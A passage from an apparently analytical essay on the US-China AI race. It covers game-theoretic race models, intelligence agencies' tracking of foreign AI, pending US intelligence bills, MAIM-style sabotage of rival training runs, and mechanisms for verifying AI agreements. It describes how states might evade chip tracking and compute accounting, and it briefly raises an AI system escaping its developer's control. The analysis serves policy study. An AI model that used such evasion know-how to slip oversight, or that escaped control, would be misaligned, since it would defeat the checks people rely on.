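There is some experimental evidence for this view, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title gives its main finding. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a similar game used to compare people with language models. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The game ends after a hidden number of rounds and the company in front wins a prize, but each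 unsafe choice it has made adds to the risk of a setback. The setback affects only the winner or tied winners, whereas the disasters in the formal models affect everyone. The experiment therefore does not show what leaders would do if they were also risking everyone else's lives.

### If safety costs less speed

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, every increase in safety reduces a team's performance by the same amount. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption and reaches a similar conclusion. If aligning AI with human aims slows the growth of its capability, and each country cares about its position relative to its rival, then both countries will do as little alignment work as they can.

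Some safety work makes AI more useful. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on *ai arms race* objected to Armstrong and colleagues' model, arguing that developers would have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, a company has commercial reasons to make a model follow instructions reliably. Other precautions, such as spending several months testing a finished model, directly slow a developer down.

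Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be extended so that complete safety reduces a team's performance by z units instead of 1. The leader's safety then becomes min(1, D/(ze)). When D is 0.2 and e is 1, reducing z from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. Reducing the performance lost to safety is therefore as good as a longer lead, and a government may find it easier to fund safety research than to gain several months on a rival.

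Reducing how much safety precautions slow teams down would not necessarily favour disclosure over secrecy, though. Halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling µ. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 56 to 19 per cent with private information and from 42 to 23 per cent with public information, making private information slightly safer than public.

Real trade-offs are unlikely to be straight lines. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues listed the straight-line trade-off among their model's restrictive assumptions, along with the assumption that states know how well their safety work will succeed. They noted earlier findings that states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave. This could happen if the quickest precautions also prevent the most accidents, since a frightened leader might keep those and drop only the slower ones.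 But if a laboratory must finish a whole programme of tests to learn anything useful, stopping halfway may save time without making anyone safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that safety improvements can backfire. If states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making it somewhat safer may lead them to deploy it. The improvement may then reduce the total risk by less than expected, or even increase it.

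### If beliefs are wrong

In these models, a state with "private information" is only mildly ignorant. It knows its own capability and the true range in which its rival's falls, but not the rival's exact capability. With public information, both states know the exact gap. Real governments can be confident and wrong, including about their own position. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also assumes that states are well informed, specifically about whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper adopts this assumption because supporters of a race rely on it, and argues that a race would be self-defeating even if the assumption holds.

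Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how much danger a leader adds by underestimating its lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.8, but the leader thinks it is 0.2. It chooses a safety of 0.2 when it could have won with 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent instead of 20. The missile race of the 1950s looks more like this kind of mistake than like the private information in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four missiles and the United States had 40.

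If the leader instead overestimates its lead, disaster can become less likely. Suppose the true lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.8, and so chooses a safety of 0.8. A laggard that knows the true gap and can see how careful the leader is overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is then about 40 per cent, half of what it would be if both knew the truth. In this case, an intelligence agency that corrected its government's mistake would help its country win but double the chance of disaster. This is perhaps the clearest way good intelligence could do harm, though it requires a close race, high enmity and an overconfident leader.

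A government cannot know in advance which mistake its agencies will correct. An agency could not avoid this problem for long by reporting only long leads, because its government would soon learn that silence meant a short lead.

### What rivals can do once they know

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once and then finds out who wins. The teams cannot make promises, monitor each other or change course. Real governments can negotiate if they discover that their capabilities are close.

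Both the leader and the laggard would gain a lot from an agreement to be safe. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If both agree to be completely safe, the leader still wins, but the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, two and a half times as much for each. However, if the leader keeps the agreement, the laggard can overtake by secretly reducing its safety to just under 0.8, which would give it about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The agreement will therefore not hold unless the leader can detect cheating in time to respond.

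If enmity is 1, an agreement is even harder, because the laggard gets nothing from the leader's safe win. The leader would have to offer something in return, such as a share of the technology. *IAEA Solution* (2022) considers such a bargain, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the most dangerous races, and warn that keeping capabilities secret could make the necessary trust harder to build.

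In recent models, rivals can keep reacting to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is no risk until the more advanced company goes beyond what safety research can handle. After that, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company can pause, see what its rival does and start again.

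If the risk is low compared with the profits, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the companies can sustain a pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies could settle into racing or pacing, depending partly on what each expects of the other. Each company restrains itself without a treaty because if it broke the pattern, its rival would respond and both would face more danger.

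Fudenberg and Koh then let companies keep new capabilities hidden for a fixed time before deploying them, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that breaks the pattern gains a head start about as long as its rivals take to notice, whether that is one month or six. Here, unlike in the one-shot models, secrecy is dangerous because it makes cheating more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model care about profits, and hidden capabilities cause no harm until deployment. An AI system that escaped its developer's control before deployment would not fit this last assumption.

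*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem when each company would like to stop if and only if its rival also stops. If they cannot monitor each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. Better monitoring might help them stop together, even when they are close. This result and Fudenberg and Koh's are a good reply to the claim that close rivals are better off not knowing about each other. But the reply applies only if rivals learn about each other's restraint soon enough to act on it. A single intelligence report showing that the gap has narrowed does not give them this information, and might have the effect Armstrong and colleagues feared.

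Knowing a rival's capability may also matter less than knowing how the rival would use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that does not know whether a rival with an overwhelming advantage from AI would use it to violate the state's sovereignty. If the weaker state fears the worst, it behaves as though its enmity were high, and evidence of a large lead may make it desperate. A leader that discloses a large lead without reassuring its rival could therefore provoke a gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of the leader. It includes the capability gap in a model where two states choose whether to race or pause, because a leader may be able to pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

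### Which kind of race is AI?

Whether disclosure would make the AI race safer depends largely on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know which steps lead to success. This describes much of today's AI development, in which companies improve models by using more compute and refining known methods. But the race has no obvious finishing line, and a company that releases the second-best model can still sell it and may release the best one a few months later. Decisiveness would rise sharply if a model became so good at AI research that even a small lead started to grow by itself.

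Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is better early in a race, when decisiveness tends to be low, and private knowledge is safer near the end. This advice would be hard to follow because governments may not recognise the final stage and can't make a rival forget what it has learned. They might also want to be able to check compliance with an agreement during that stage, when secrecy is safer according to the model.

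In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes a race with public information more dangerous because the average gap between the two strongest teams shrinks, from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. With private information, more teams can make the race safer if µ is high, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. A developer whose nearest rival is domestic may know a great deal about that rival without help from an intelligence agency.

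The danger also depends on whether only the winner can cause a disaster. A company that comes second in AI will probably deploy its model anyway, and a rogue or misused model could do harm whoever built it. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's precautions to affect the risk, the race became more dangerous at every level of knowledge. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in it.

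Finally, these models assume that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners even if it thinks a small lead is unimportant, because it believes its rival thinks otherwise. They also warn that exaggerated claims about fast and certain progress could increase the risk by making states think that cutting corners is worthwhile. A government could estimate the gap accurately and still misjudge how much its rival thinks the gap matters.

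## The view that intelligence is for warning and advantage

The dominant view in Washington is that agencies should track foreign AI so that the United States stays ahead and no rival can surprise it. Its supporters want better data as much as Hannas and Chang do, but mainly to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, a government that learns of a rival's AGI only after it exists will be too late to prevent that advantage.

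Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation, gave senators an example of such a surprise. In testimony that The Washington Times (2025) reported in March, he said AGI might be so good at finding flaws in an enemy's defences that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not strike back in the same way.

A government that wants to go as fast as it can, whatever its lead, has little use for an estimate of that lead when setting its pace. The estimate still helps with other decisions. If power companies are warned that a rival will soon have a dangerous model, they know how long they have to repair their software, and officials can see from a steady record of the gap whether restrictions on chip exports are working. But such a government would not use four months of a nine-month lead for testing, so accurate knowledge of the lead loses its main safety benefit.

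### What Washington could have known about DeepSeek

The usual example of a surprise is DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many of the leading American developers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article published soon afterwards.

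DeepSeek had been operating openly. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, the year it was founded, describing its pursuit of AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards compute costs. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written several times about DeepSeek's capabilities.

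Some of these signs are more useful in hindsight than they would have been at the time. A flattering profile and a large office are evidence of ambition, but an analyst who flagged every Chinese start-up with both would probably have produced a long list. SemiAnalysis's articles were better evidence because they dealt with DeepSeek's abilities. V3 was better still, because DeepSeek published it weeks before R1 and any government could have tested it. The alarm came only after R1. To that extent, Washington was slow to notice a model already on the internet, so more spies would not have helped it notice sooner.

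Outsiders can't tell what the intelligence agencies knew, because most of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, but this doesn't show that any analyst warned anyone. The Cipher Brief infers from policymakers' surprise that the agencies had done no more than initial research. That may be right, but policymakers would have been just as surprised if the agencies had written an accurate warning that senior officials didn't read or didn't believe. Officials who were warned and did nothing may also have a reason to say that nobody saw it coming.

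The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If analysts missed DeepSeek, the agencies need more people who read Chinese and understand AI. Hiring them would not fix the problem if leaders ignored a warning.

### Old complaints about neglect

The agencies had heard this criticism long before DeepSeek existed. In an unclassified report published in November 2013, the commission on intelligence research that Hannas and Chang cited warned that the growing pace of scientific discovery worldwide would "heighten the risk of strategic or tactical surprise", a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *US Intelligence Challenged by Foreign Technological Innovation*. The commission wanted the agencies to renew their emphasis on scientific and technical intelligence, coordinate competing programmes, and deliver intelligence that officials could act on more quickly.

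In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, made a similar criticism in an interview with The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough, and that the president and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted to change this. Ellis said the CIA was taking "a very broad look" at possible routes to AGI but would not give specifics. He expected "a race between us and the Chinese" to build, protect and govern AI.

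The neglect Ellis describes was probably real. New leaders have an interest in saying that their predecessors neglected something, but Ellis's account agrees with the commission's and with that of Hannas and Chang, who had no stake in Ratcliffe's reforms. It is harder to say how much of the neglect remains, because the CIA does not publish how many people it assigns to Chinese AI.

The Cipher Brief proposes that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, regularly compare foreign and American progress in important technologies and brief Congress and the public every year. It also proposes loosening the rules on analysts' contact with American companies. At the time, analysts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting a company directly, because the agencies treated the contact as a form of intelligence collection. Such rules seem poorly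 suited to AI, because the people best able to judge a Chinese model often work for its American competitors. Those people also have commercial reasons to exaggerate or play down the competition, so analysts would need to check what they heard.

These proposals would help with calibration as well as competition. But the article also calls for the agencies to help slow rivals' progress in AI, which gives the rivals a reason to hide that progress.

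### What Congress has done

Congress's main step towards forecasting advanced AI came in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to produce long-range forecasts and policy recommendations for advanced AI, including AGI, according to Fox News' *Congress unveils 900B defense bill targeting China tech bans investment crackdown*. The forecasts would be of little use to the Pentagon if they left out China, and even with them it would still need current estimates of what Chinese laboratories have already built.

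The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, deals with AI at more length. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it 14 to 3 on 20 May 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the bill would pay for more intelligence officers and more collection against adversaries, though the detailed budget is classified.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center 180 days to set up a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The NSA could tell a developer that foreign hackers were inside its network, that someone was planning to sabotage its training data, or that a foreign company was copying its model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

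The pilot would do little to help developers decide how fast to develop AI. It covers foreign threats to American AI and misuse of it, and companies could use what they learned "solely" to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity. Even if a laboratory learned from the NSA that its Chinese rivals were a year behind, it could not use that to justify another four months of testing.

Another section would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export of American model parameters, advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and before the United States joined any agreement on AI with a foreign government. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the committee knew of no formal way to ensure that such an assessment reached the president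 and Congress before an important export. Each assessment would examine the buyer's export controls, its ties with China, and the consequences if it passed the technology on.

As written, the requirement covers every such licence, which could keep many analysts busy with paperwork. It would also apply to an agreement with China itself. Analysts could then tell the president whether the United States could detect cheating, but the 90-day period might be a problem if both governments wanted to respond quickly to an accident.

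None of the sections that the committee summarises requires a standing estimate of foreign frontier AI. The bill would, however, set up a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The committee also orders the Director of National Intelligence, in its report, to review how well the agencies follow China's activities in the space around the Moon and to provide a plan for improvement, with its yearly cost for five years. The committee gives no comparable public order on AI, though it could have put one in its classified annex. The bill would also end a programme to promote foreign languages that the agencies consider critical, although Hannas and Chang complain that too few analysts read Chinese.

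The House has its own version, H.R. 9624, which its intelligence committee approved in a closed meeting on 20 July 2026. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) quoted its chairman as saying the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". ExecutiveGov's summary lists more money for using frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and a larger role for the NSA centre. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) adds that the bill would clarify how agencies pay for open-source intelligence. Neither account mentions a standing estimate of foreign AI. Most of the AI provisions they describe concern how American intelligence agencies should use AI, rather than how they should assess China's.

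Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) showed no full House vote by late July, and in early November ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* still listed committee approval as the latest House action. There is no sign that the full Senate has voted either. In recent years, Congress has passed the annual intelligence act as part of the defence act. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence act's future uncertain after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. The bills will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

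### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some people want advance warning of a rival's AGI so that their government can stop the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, and would therefore use force to prevent it. A threatened state might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, it might bomb the data centre or its power supply.

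Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because an AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. Neither side should make a bid for dominance if it knows that the other would sabotage the attempt.

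Nuclear deterrence and MAIM depend on intelligence in different ways. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when there is little doubt that one has happened. Under MAIM, a state must attack before its rival finishes, based on an estimate of what the rival is building and how close it is to completion.

For the threat to deter, the threatened state must be able to do several things:

- It has to notice the project while there is still time to stop it.
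- It must be able to distinguish an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary training run, or from chips that are answering customers' questions.
- It has to find the parts that matter, which may include copies of the model at other sites.
- After an attack, it needs to find out whether the project has really stopped.

The state building the AI must believe that its rival can do all this. It must also believe that the rival would notice if the state held back. Otherwise, the state might expect sabotage either way and decide it has nothing to lose by continuing.

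Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses K if sabotage stops it, both compared with holding back. If the rival has probability q of detecting and stopping the project in time, the state goes ahead when (1 − q)G > qK. To deter the state, the rival's intelligence must be good enough to raise q above G/(G + K).

| Gain from success, compared with loss from sabotage | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
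|---|---|
| Equal | More than 50% |
| 3 times as large | More than 75% |
| 9 times as large | More than 90% |

If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project and an 80 per cent chance of stopping what it detects, q is 64 per cent. That deters only a state in the first row. To deter a state in the last row, both chances would have to be about 95 per cent. So the belief that superintelligence brings lasting dominance, which makes sabotage seem necessary, also makes the threat of sabotage less likely to work.

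The threatened state can make up for poor intelligence by threatening something worse, since a larger K lowers the chance of detection needed to deter its rival. But the rival may doubt that the state would start a war between nuclear powers over a training run.

### Objections to the threat, and replies

The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their data centres more transparent to each other, which would help. A supporter can add that deterrence needs only a good chance of detection, and that very large projects are hard to hide. This is convincing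 as long as superintelligence needs enormous compute. If a laboratory could reach it through a better method, on chips it was already using for customers, satellite images would show nothing new.

Another objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states build data centres far from cities and announce their escalation ladders in advance, that is, the order in which they would move from milder to harsher attacks. These measures would reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but a state might still respond to a cyberattack on its most valuable project with something worse.

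CNAS also doubts that the first country with AGI would automatically dominate, because it would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. If CNAS is right, a country that is behind has less reason to risk war. One objection is that governments act on what they fear. A leader who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of permanent defeat may risk war before finding out how well AGI works in practice.

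Barnett and Scher's objection, that laboratories would have to be secure against terrorists but open enough for rival states to monitor, also applies to MAIM. MAIM is also awkward for those in Washington who want intelligence to secure an American lead, because the United States is ahead and the first target for sabotage is therefore probably American. A government can't comfortably rely on MAIM to stop China while trying to reach superintelligence first itself.

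### Preparing to stop a Chinese lead

CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. He examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, assuming that it is imminent or already exists. He takes no position on whether or when AGI will actually arrive, so TechRadar's statement that he regards it as inevitable is misleading.

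CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier models have passed. It also proposes an exercise for officials to work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China succeeds first. If another country were in the lead, one option would be to sabotage its systems by cyberattack or physical infiltration, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to a passage quoted by TechRadar. Bombing is the "final option" and the most dangerous.

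An exercise is not a plan to attack, and a government that has thought through a strike in advance may be less likely to order one in a panic. CNAS also recommends talking to China about AGI. But Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* says Stokes wants agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures. An agency that starts with the action and then looks for evidence to justify it may give too little attention to evidence against it. It would be safer to instruct agencies to decide in advance what evidence would rule out a strike.

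CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal of Chinese AI the way it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. An American agency that assumed China was racing for AGI could therefore mistake a large commercial project for the start of that race.

Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* shows how China's state media received the proposal. The newspaper called the talk of strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggested that such ideas could become American policy when think-tank staff moved into government. It did not mention CNAS's recommendation of diplomatic channels. Global Times is not a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe, but those leaders now have a public reason to suspect that American interest in their data centres is a search for targets.

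### Whether such an estimate can still reassure anyone

Suppose an agency watches 200 large foreign training runs, ten of which are real attempts at superintelligence. It flags 90 per cent of the real attempts and 10 per cent of the ordinary runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real attempts | 9 | 1 |
| 190 ordinary runs | 19 | 171 |

Only nine of the 28 flagged runs, or 32 per cent, are real. A government should sabotage a run if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the harm prevented, is greater than the harm the sabotage would cause, including any retaliation. If a missile strike would cause half as much harm as it prevents, the government needs to be at least 50 per cent sure, so it should hold back. If it believes a cyberattack would cause only a twentieth as much harm as it prevents, 5 per cent is enough. It would then sabotage all 28 runs, although about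 two-thirds of them were for ordinary models. A government therefore needs the least evidence for sabotage that does little harm and is easy to deny, and it will attack by mistake more often if it believes retaliation is unlikely.

The agency's estimates can still reassure its own government. Only one of the 172 runs it did not flag (0.6 per cent) is a real attempt, so a government that trusts this figure can leave those runs alone. Even an agency that serves a policy of sabotage may therefore prevent some attacks.

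However, the policy makes the estimates less reliable. A country that expects foreign agencies to use what they learn for sabotage will spread its chips over more sites, disguise its purchases and limit what its engineers can say. If these measures cut the share of real attempts that the agency detects from 90 to 50 per cent, five of the 176 unflagged runs would be real attempts, and the chance that an unflagged run was dangerous would rise about fivefold, to 2.8 per cent. An attack also tends to destroy the access that made it possible, because the victim looks for the way in and closes it.

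The country under surveillance is much less reassured. It can't see the foreign agency's estimate, so it can't know that the agency has judged it harmless. If its engineers find foreign software in a data centre's network, they can't easily tell whether it was put there to read test scores or to ruin the next training run, because the same access often allows both. A government that is spying only to learn whether it has time to be careful may therefore look as if it is preparing an attack.

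A country that is not racing for superintelligence would have less to fear from sabotage if foreign agencies knew this. But to show them, it would have to reveal what its largest data centres are doing, and their location and power supply are as useful for attacking them as for checking on them. The country would be more willing to disclose this information if the other side disclosed as much in return, or if it could prove what its chips were computing without revealing where they were.

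## The view that agreed disclosure works better than spying

A spy can tell a government what a rival is doing, but this does little to end a race, because the rival doesn't know what the government has learned. Suppose an engineer tells American intelligence that a Chinese laboratory has paused its largest training run to fix a safety problem. Washington could now slow down too, with less fear of falling behind. But Beijing, unaware of the leak, has no reason to expect anything in return for the pause. If Washington reveals its evidence, Chinese security officers will start looking for the engineer. If Washington claims to know without giving evidence, Beijing may think it is bluffing.

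Spying is also a poor way to establish that something isn't happening. It can reveal a secret training run, but an agency that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. A government that is holding back on AI development therefore can't count on foreign spies to notice, and a rival that expects it to lie is unlikely to believe its own statements.

Some researchers conclude that governments should agree to tell each other certain facts and let each other check them. *Verification* uses methods both sides have accepted to check whether a declaration or promise is true. It would let a government prove that it was showing restraint, and both sides could negotiate from the same figures without exposing anyone's sources. It could also give governments the prompt notice of cheating that restraint depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

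### Declaring and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They assumed that both governments strongly wanted the agreement, but that either might use all the resources of a state to cheat.

The parties would begin by declaring how many AI chips they have and where. These declarations would not be proof, but they would give inspectors a list to check. The obvious way to cheat is to leave chips off the list, so Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can share a single training run. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so monitors could count the chips as they leave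 the factory. A country could still evade the count by smuggling, and monitors would also have to find chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips and the supply chain among the jobs governments need to start early.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This would show whether the declared chips are where their owner claims, but not what they are being used for, and it would not reveal any undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

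A chip could also report its own location, so its owner would not have to host a visit from inspectors. It would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each one. If a reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The inspectors would learn only the chip's rough location, so a government that fears an attack on its data centres would not have to reveal exactly where they are. However, each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

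### Checking what the chips are doing

It is harder to verify that a known data centre is not training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called *compute accounting*, in which the owner keeps a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the log and work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose two governments agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows how much chip time the owner of sites with 50,000 chips each would have to explain to rule out such a run.

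| Period covered | Chip-hours available | Share the owner must explain | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site for 90 days | 108 million | 36% | 3 |
| One site for a year | 438 million | 84% | 18 |
| Ten sites for a year | 4,380 million | 98% | 188 |

The last column gives the number of log entries that inspectors would have to pick at random and rerun for a 95 per cent chance of catching a false one. It assumes that the owner has disguised one forbidden run as ordinary work, that all entries are the same size, and that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. Even 188 checks is a small number for ten large data centres, so inspectors would need to repeat little of the work.

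Both sides would have to trust the data centre that re-ran the log entries not to leak them, since they may contain a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A cheater could also spread a run over many small sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, in the hope that the agreement exempted them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the compute, the limit would have to fall by half, and cheating would become easier to hide.

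Other methods reveal less about the work itself. Inspectors could try to infer what chips are doing from their power consumption, though a determined state could probably disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions need to send out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections between them and a very slow connection to the outside could therefore serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large shared training run. This restriction needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to confirm that nobody has added a cable.

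A more ambitious proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the work in the log. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They still think checks on chip use are difficult overall, especially against a state. Their limit on training compute is also only a rough proxy for danger, and they accept that a future agreement may have to cover what developers do after the main training run and how they use the finished model.

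### Testing models and questioning people

Governments could disclose capabilities more directly by letting each other test their models. The testers would need to know that they had the real model and not a weaker copy, and the hosts would need to know that nobody could steal it. Some chips already have a sealed area where only software approved by both sides can run and neither side can see the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such a test to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state. They also said that the science of testing was immature, so both sides might agree on a test and still learn little from it.

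Interviews and whistleblowers need no new hardware. Engineers know things that cameras cannot record, such as whether a laboratory has an undeclared project or skipped a safety test that it reported as complete. Scher and Thiergart judge that both methods have strong precedents and are likely to be effective and useful for checking claims about almost anything. But a government could coach its engineers, threaten them, or keep a secret project so small that nobody the inspectors meet has heard of it. An engineer who talks to foreign inspectors may also look like a spy to the domestic police. An agreement would therefore have to make such reports legal and give people a safe way to submit them, which would be hard for either country to accept.

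Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the mechanisms they studied require years of research first. Early verification is possible because access can make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector can be stationed next to a chip if no processor can prove what the chip is doing. An early agreement would therefore be much more intrusive than a later one, and harder for a secretive government to accept.

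### Preparing to slow automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined their request in a report later that year. It found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, which leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted by 2028. But it thought nobody knew how much this would speed up AI progress as a whole, and noted that independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

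IFP wants governments and companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky, but it does not recommend slowing down now. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move chips and researchers to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

This plan is harder to carry out than a limit on training, because someone has to tell permitted research from forbidden research on the same chips. IFP does not think anyone can do this reliably yet. It reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. A reliable agreement today would probably require governments to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

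IFP proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lead a consortium with industry to build and test the missing tools, including a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In one contest, teams would run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This seems a good way to test the methods, since both sides of a real agreement would have strong incentives to tamper with them. IFP also describes AI inspectors, which would read a company's confidential records, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, though, and each would have obvious reason to suspect an AI built by the other.

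IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to gain time and leverage. That makes sense for the United States, but China could reasonably suspect that an American offer to pace AI development together was meant to keep it behind. Verification cannot remove this suspicion, because it shows only whether a country is keeping an agreement, and China would first need a reason to sign one.

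### What a laggard would get in return

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes a deal in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research in return. They took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

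Neither side could rely on a deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader can break the deal instead. Suppose the laggard is nine months behind and stops work for a year while the leader continues. It is then 21 months behind and has little hope of catching up, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

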